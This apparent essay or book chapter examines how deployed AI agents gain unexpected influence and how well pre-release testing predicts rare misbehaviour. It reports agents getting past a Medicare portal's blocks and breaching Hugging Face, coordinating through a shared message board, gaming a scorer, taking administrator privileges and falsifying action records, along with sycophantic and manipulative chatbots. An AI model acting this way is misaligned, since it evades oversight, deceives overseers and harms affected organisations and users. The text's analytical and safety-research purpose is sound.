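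Hopman and colleagues also got high rates by inserting passages designed to make their agents more independent and goal-directed, though passages from real products rarely had this effect. The resulting behaviour was fragile, and in one case removing a single tool reduced it from 59% of runs to 3%. An agent firmly set on gaining influence would presumably have tried some of its other tools.

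## How a deployed policy gains more influence than expected

A policy can gain a lot of influence without seeking it. People may connect it to a network, run thousands of copies or give it millions of users, and it may change the data that later versions learn from. Some of the cases below come from ordinary use, and others come from developers' tests of models that no customer had used.

### Tools and networks

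An agent works in a loop in which a model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. These commands may give the agent access to more than its developer intended. For example, if a public website has a security flaw, an agent that can open the site may also be able to access what the flaw exposes, even if the developer has never heard of the site.

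A person with a web browser could often reach the same things as an agent, but most people stop when a site denies them access. An agent's influence in practice therefore depends on what its policy does after it is denied access, which is hard to predict when the policy is opaque.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a government research institute. According to ministers quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal also blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks.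 It read some of the portal's internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI had expected the agent to look up some statistics. The model was unreleased and the company was still evaluating it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so the task was part of the testing. The agent ran without the usual safeguards for public models, but it could reach real websites. OpenAI also had some warning. In its technical report on a later incident, it acknowledges that an internal team had seen an agent accessing the internet without permission around 26 May, more than three weeks before the breach.

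Opacity played some part in the breach, because nobody could have told from the model's weights that it would treat a refusal as an obstacle. But the breach probably had more to do with people's choice to run a half-tested model on the open internet with fewer safeguards than usual, and with the portal being a dated system with a flaw in it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

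Nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. The team emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without that email.

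Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July 2026. Three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Developers do not need to know much about a model's internals to see what could go wrong when they ask it to attack practice targets and leave a route open to real ones. The failure was mainly in the test environment, although a model that checked whether its target was real would have done less damage.

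Incidents of this kind are usually reported without saying how often similar runs went well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, counted 122 runs of its own cyber-security tests. In 10 of them (about 8%), agents took actions that the testers had not authorised, 19 in total. OpenAI, whose models were involved in an incident at AISI, says that those evaluations had internet access and reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary deployment.

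The AISI figures also suggest that the actions were clustered. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, but if they had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about 18. Some tasks may have been more likely to lead an agent to cross a boundary, or an agent that had crossed one boundary may have been more likely to cross another.

### Many copies acting together

Once a developer has a trained model, running a thousand copies takes no more design work than running one. If the copies can communicate, a discovery that only one in a thousand makes becomes available to all of them. Because they run the same policy, a message that gets one copy to join a project will probably get many others to join.

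This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone in an isolated container with no direct internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking.

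OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board by asking for help with a task it could not solve. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

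The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this agent, sometimes through several intermediaries. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to take part.

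The attack spread in the same way. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

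### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that seem impossible, and an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, which are 22% of the set, account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

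The agents acquired a great deal of influence, apparently without valuing it for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The leading coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Its run ended soon afterwards, however, which may also explain this. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents mistook this for a temporary fault and decided to wait.

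Judging by their behaviour, though, the agents did seek influence, in order to get a better score. They obtained administrator privileges on OpenAI's own systems and studied how to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents' motive made little difference to the damage to Hugging Face. It matters more for prevention, because removing the impossible tasks would remove much of the reason for such an attack, but not for agents that valued access for its own sake.

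The evidence about the agents' motives has some weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that their account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without disclosure.

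### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network, and staff traced it to agents that were using a shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator privileges, took the service offline, fixed the flaw they had used, and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. The next day, the agents found another way to leave notes. The leaders of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board.

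The main causes were a shared service that was supposed to be harmless, a task set that included impossible tasks, and decisions to carry on. Opacity contributed earlier, during training. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems.

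Much of this could have been seen if anyone had looked. The models wrote openly about their attempts at deception in their chains of thought, the text they produce while working on a task. OpenAI says that the automated monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it is plausible because OpenAI found the pattern by reading old chains of thought and did not need to interpret any weights.

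It is still unclear why the model learned to do this. OpenAI believes that agents learned to collaborate in training, where they worked together through an approved tool, and that the habit carried over to agents working on unrelated tasks without the tool. The Decoder reports that METR has asked whether investigators can trace such behaviour to particular training runs. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover that question. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the developers trained a useful skill but could not tell how far it would generalise.

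In a separate episode, OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. A few notes from a single agent would have been a nuisance at most.

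### Effects on users

A chatbot with no tools affects the world only through its readers, but it may have many. An update can shift its advice to all of them in the same direction, whereas a bad human adviser misleads only a few clients, and other advisers make different mistakes.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI intended the update to improve the model's personality and make better use of feedback and memory. Users soon found that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

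OpenAI had tested the update before release, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

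Opacity matters more here than in the network cases. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody could work out from the training set-up how the changes would combine. Some people still noticed the problem just by talking to the model, but OpenAI released it anyway.

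The update's effect on what people did is hard to measure, because nobody knows what they would have done with less flattering advice. Experiments on persuasion avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random and comparing the groups. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

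An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), gives some idea of where this ability comes from. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more so. The models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A developer who trained a model to give fuller answers might therefore make it more persuasive without meaning to, though the study did not test that.

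People in these experiments had agreed to talk to someone about a chosen topic, and they usually saw only one side of the argument. Outside an experiment, they can end the conversation or hear the opposing view from a friend. The results show that current models can change people's minds when set up to do so, but not how often a general-purpose assistant does this in ordinary use.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used an automated classifier to look for three kinds of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot: the user might come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, if someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, and the chatbot declares that the partner is after hearing one side, the user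 could end up with a distorted view of the relationship.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for a distorted view of reality, about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted action. Milder forms appeared in around 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they rose over the period studied, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

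These rates are low, but the first would still mean roughly 770 cases per million conversations. They also measure only potential, because the classifier had access to what users and the chatbot wrote, but usually not to what users did next. Some people who ask a chatbot to write a difficult message will read it and send something else. The study cannot determine whether users were worse off than they would have been with a bad self-help book or no advice at all.

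The researchers also found that users rated conversations higher when they had more potential for disempowerment. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would tend to get more such conversations, just as OpenAI got more flattery by training on user ratings.

### Policies that change their own scores

A search for a better policy usually relies on the assumption that the data will not change during the search. This holds for the cat and dog classifier, because labelling a picture does not change what cats look like. It fails for a video recommender, because the videos it shows people may change what they want to watch, and their later clicks determine its score.

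*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper is mainly about whether training rewards a policy for causing such a shift, which can depend on details of the search other than the score the developer wrote down.

Suppose a recommender makes one choice a day for each user. It can show a popular clip, which gets one click today, or the opening of an addictive series, which gets no clicks today but adds two tomorrow. A learning algorithm that counts only today's clicks will choose the popular clip. Over ten days, this gets ten clicks. Choosing the series every day gets no clicks on the first day and two on each of the other nine, for a total of 18.

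Suppose the developer trains many copies of the recommender side by side, and every ten days replaces the worst with altered versions of the best. This is a common way to choose settings such as the learning rate. Copies that happen to show the series will get the most clicks, so the selection favours them, although each copy still learns only from today's clicks. The developer has introduced an incentive to change users' habits without writing it into any score.

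Krueger and colleagues tested for this effect with a small game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner could give up some reward now to get more later. The learners were meant to maximise only immediate reward, but with an outer layer of selection they sometimes learned to make that trade. As a remedy, the researchers proposed moving the learners between environments at every step. In the example, each copy would then serve different users every day, and the extra clicks from the series would go to another copy.

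These were very simple games, and later researchers used more realistic simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders by reinforcement learning to keep simulated users engaged over time. Some of the policies shifted users' preferences in ways they would arguably not have wanted. Carroll and colleagues suggest using past data to predict such shifts before deployment, and penalising policies that would push preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone. This requires deciding which changes are acceptable, since people often welcome a change of taste.

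Evidence from real recommenders is mixed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts first copy the viewing histories of real YouTube users and then follow only the site's recommendations. These accounts mostly ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of about 1,200 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile political content they saw changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So reordering a feed can change how its users feel, but these studies don't show that real recommenders have learned to do this to increase engagement.

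Language models trained on users' ratings could learn to target the users who are easiest to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where only 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers programmed the vulnerable users themselves, so the result shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation but doesn't show how many real people it would affect.

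In the Hugging Face incident, earlier copies of a policy changed the environment in which later copies learned. According to OpenAI, agents in training first wrote notes into shared services as a form of memory, or just to test the system. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they were not alone, and used the same services to ask for help. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and the research model trained while the message board was available. OpenAI reports no sign that the first agents left notes to affect training, so the policies seem to have caused this change by accident and then learned to exploit it.

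### How large is the risk?

Grace and colleagues themselves rightly object that the argument from powerful black boxes does not estimate the size of the risk. If opacity made a catastrophe ten times as likely, the probability could rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, or from 1% to 10%, and the argument is equally consistent with both.

The harm in the cases so far has been modest. In the first known case of an AI agent hacking an Australian government website, the Medicare agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of some internal files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches in Australia, most of them far larger. In 2022 alone, breaches exposed data on 9.5 million customers of the telephone company Optus and about 9.7 million current and former customers of the insurer Medibank.

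It is hard to calculate how often deployed agents misbehave. By October 2026, OpenAI had reviewed billions of runs and notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The review was still going on, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. But most of those runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to misbehave, and nobody knows how many incidents the review missed. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 has a clear denominator, but it comes from tests of hacking, where out-of-bounds actions are easier to take than in office work.

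A policy can be capable of more harm than it causes in one incident. The attack on Hugging Face weakened greatly around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. If the runs had continued, or if the agents had found something more valuable than program code, the same behaviour could have done more damage. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in a post on Planned Obsolescence.

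The cases therefore support the claim that developers can badly underestimate a policy's influence. They provide very little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because none came close to one and there are too few to extrapolate from.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions limit how much influence AI systems receive. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They think a model's capabilities are a poor guide to its effects, because a hospital or bank has to buy it, connect it, train staff and satisfy regulators. People can discover the model's faults during that time.

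They apply this to the fear that an AI system will pursue a badly specified goal to catastrophic lengths. They argue that such a system would have to perform reliably in less important decisions long before anyone let it make important ones, and that a system that interpreted its instructions in absurd ways would fail early. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation, because whether an action is harmful depends on context. They prefer measures that engineers already use with other unreliable components, such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs.

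Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. OpenAI estimates that its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. The weights are the same in both cases, so most of the difference comes from the software and instructions. The measures OpenAI announced after the attack, including narrower network access, separate layers of isolation and better alarms, don't depend on understanding how the model works and are close to the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

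Their argument that systems must earn influence fits these incidents less well, because it assumes that an unproven system has little influence while people are testing it. The agents that entered Medicare's portal and Hugging Face's servers had not earned anyone's trust, and nobody at either organisation had decided to give them access. They got it during the kind of evaluation that is supposed to come before such decisions. Tests of systems that are good at hacking have to be contained at least as securely as the products, but OpenAI's evaluations had fewer safeguards than its products.

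Slow adoption offers little protection against effects on users, either. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but its patients can use a chatbot without waiting for that approval. Only OpenAI had to approve the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company withdrew it within days, after users complained, and that this is how people normally deal with a defective product. That is fair for a fault as obvious as flattery, but a model that manipulated only 2% of its users would probably attract fewer complaints, and the manipulated users might rate it highly.

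Institutions responded slowly to the Medicare breach. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. On 10 November 2026 the government said it would set up a regulator and require AI companies to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, Australia will largely depend on AI companies to report incidents voluntarily.

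## What tests before release can predict

Developers can't predict an opaque policy's behaviour from the model's weights, so before release they run it on test queries and count the bad answers, much as a drug company counts side effects in a trial. But users send a popular model far more queries than developers can test, and for that reason alone the tests can miss a rare fault.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

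Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, independently each time. The chance that testers see this at least once in 10,000 conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about once in a million uses, testers who try it far fewer times than that before release will almost certainly see no dangerous advice. If people then use the chatbot 100 million times, we should expect about 100 cases.

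The testers do not know the true rate, but a clean result lets them put an upper bound on it. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which 10,000 clean tests in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, as in the drug trial with 3,000 patients. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce 30,000 cases in 100 million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean tests, and they would have to judge every answer.

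How much this matters depends on the harm in each case. One successful attack on a hospital could do far more harm than thirty thousand clumsy poems. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but in the Hugging Face incident one agent's discovery led hundreds of other agents to join in.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model normally picks its words at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same query can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query will usually miss a behaviour whose elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000.

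Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such a test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training, to five fairly small open models. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

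| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge mislabelled 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of the requests would appear in the second column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Two models that look equally safe when tested on one answer per request can still differ when people ask repeatedly.

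### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared in testing. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually include some with even higher ones. They estimate how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

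1. Draw a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected after release. Measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction of queries that score at least as high, which is 1/1,000 for the top query and 1/100 for the tenth.
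4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction as a function of ψ.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Write Q(n) for the score that only one query in n reaches. Since Q(n) is on the line,

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b,

where a and b come from the fit. The left side equals −log n, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To turn the forecast back into a probability, we undo the two logarithms: p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

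For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the query at the 1-in-100 level and 1 in 10,000 for the query at the 1-in-1,000 level. With only two points, we don't need a least-squares fit. The line through them has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52, and it gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| Level of query | ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
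| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Powers of ten give a quick check of this. The measured probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrank in magnitude by a third when the queries became ten times rarer. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

Testers who sampled one answer to each of their 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. Yet among 100,000 queries, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer is forecast to do so about once in 60 attempts.

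The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the final figure would be about 0.3%. Using ten points reduces this problem but does not remove it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values tends towards one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the fraction of values above x is

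1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

which for large x is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls as developers train it for longer. That is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the worst queries will follow one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

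To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training. They compared the method's forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

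The straight-line method missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50, and the log-normal method by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this percentage and the average were calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. The log-normal method probably does worse because the shape of its bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are only weakly related to the worst ones.

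The methods differed even more when the researchers forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a set threshold, such as 50%. The straight-line method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal method by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling. But a model could word the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

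They also applied the method to influence-seeking. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and measured how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no prompt in the test set had reached 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points for their method and 18 for the log-normal method. A model may also behave differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

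None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because the researchers had to measure the actual result to check each forecast. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Finding rare answers cheaply

To use this method on whole answers, testers need to measure tiny elicitation probabilities without using much compute. Angell and colleagues do this by importance sampling, which means sampling from a model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the difference.

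Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples would probably not include it. Researchers then alter the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and the altered model gives the same answer 20% of the time. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 100 times. Each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's probability.

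In practice there are many possible harmful answers, each with its own ratio. On the five open models, the method gave about the same results as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

Elicitation probabilities also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an elicitation probability of about one in a million, while one rephrasing had a probability of 19%. That was the highest of the 25, so it is not typical, but millions of users will produce far more than 25 phrasings.

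Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. However, they seem to have split the rephrasings at random, so most of the unseen requests would have closely resembled some of those used to make the predictions. Predicting how a model will respond to requests on new subjects is harder.

It is harder to predict what a rare behaviour will look like when it happens, and a developer who wants to prevent it needs realistic examples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for generating such examples. The researchers, most of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, used a small Qwen model to generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts, a billion in all. They labelled every answer for seven easily recognised features, such as a swear word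 or a Chinese character, then chose 21 tasks in which the feature's probability ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

With so many real examples, the researchers could measure how closely each method's examples matched the rare answers in which the model shows the feature. No method produced close matches with little compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results stayed unrealistic even when the researchers used more compute to choose the instruction. Training the model on real examples produced much closer matches, but it caught up with the low-compute methods only after about a million runs of the model. Most of those runs go into finding the examples, because finding one example of a feature that appears once in 100,000 answers takes about 100,000 runs.

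Xun and colleagues also tested a version of Angell and colleagues' altered models. On one task, where the rare feature was a swear word, the altered model produced strings of broken words that included the swear word, while the original model's answers were ordinary sentences that contained it. The method worked for only some features. It may have suited Angell and colleagues' requests because a model's tendency to refuse is relatively easy to reduce.

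The benchmark is deliberately simple, with a tiny model and answers of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is a poor guide to the exact resources the methods would need on large models. The methods' failures are more informative, because most real tasks are harder. When the researchers tried two behaviours that only another language model could judge, including direct encouragement of suicide, every method did worse.

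Outside testers usually cannot access a commercial model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only the model's answers to estimate the frequency of rare events in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an answer longer than 1,000 words. The testers keep those prompts and vary them slightly, discarding variants whose answers are not longer than 1,000 words. If one in ten of the new set gets more than 3,000 words, then about one in a hundred of the original prompts does. The method needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers.

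Eshra and colleagues used a random process to select the strings of tokens that served as prompts, and their estimates changed considerably when they used a different process. They therefore warn that their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. In a separate line of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate such probabilities from the weights (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024).

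### Test queries and real ones

Every method so far can only predict behaviour on queries like the ones it starts from. If the cat and dog classifier's testers photograph their animals only indoors, they can't calculate from those photos how accurate it will be outdoors. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and don't test what happens when this is false.

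OpenAI has tried to make the assumption true by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measured the same rates in real use. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026.

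In 92% of cases where the rate of a prohibited kind of content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 54% of them. Across three releases, the simulation's forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates.

But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than a forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. OpenAI had stated in advance that it expected the simulation to do better. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates hardly changed, and the simulation's errors were larger than those changes. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8.

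Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product's, and less came from the conversations. If the simulated software had matched exactly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

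This result is hopeful because engineers can make test software more realistic. Realism is harder to achieve for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent, as happened with Medicare's portal. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer distinguish simulated work from real work better than chance. They tested this on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, for which OpenAI had unusually complete records.

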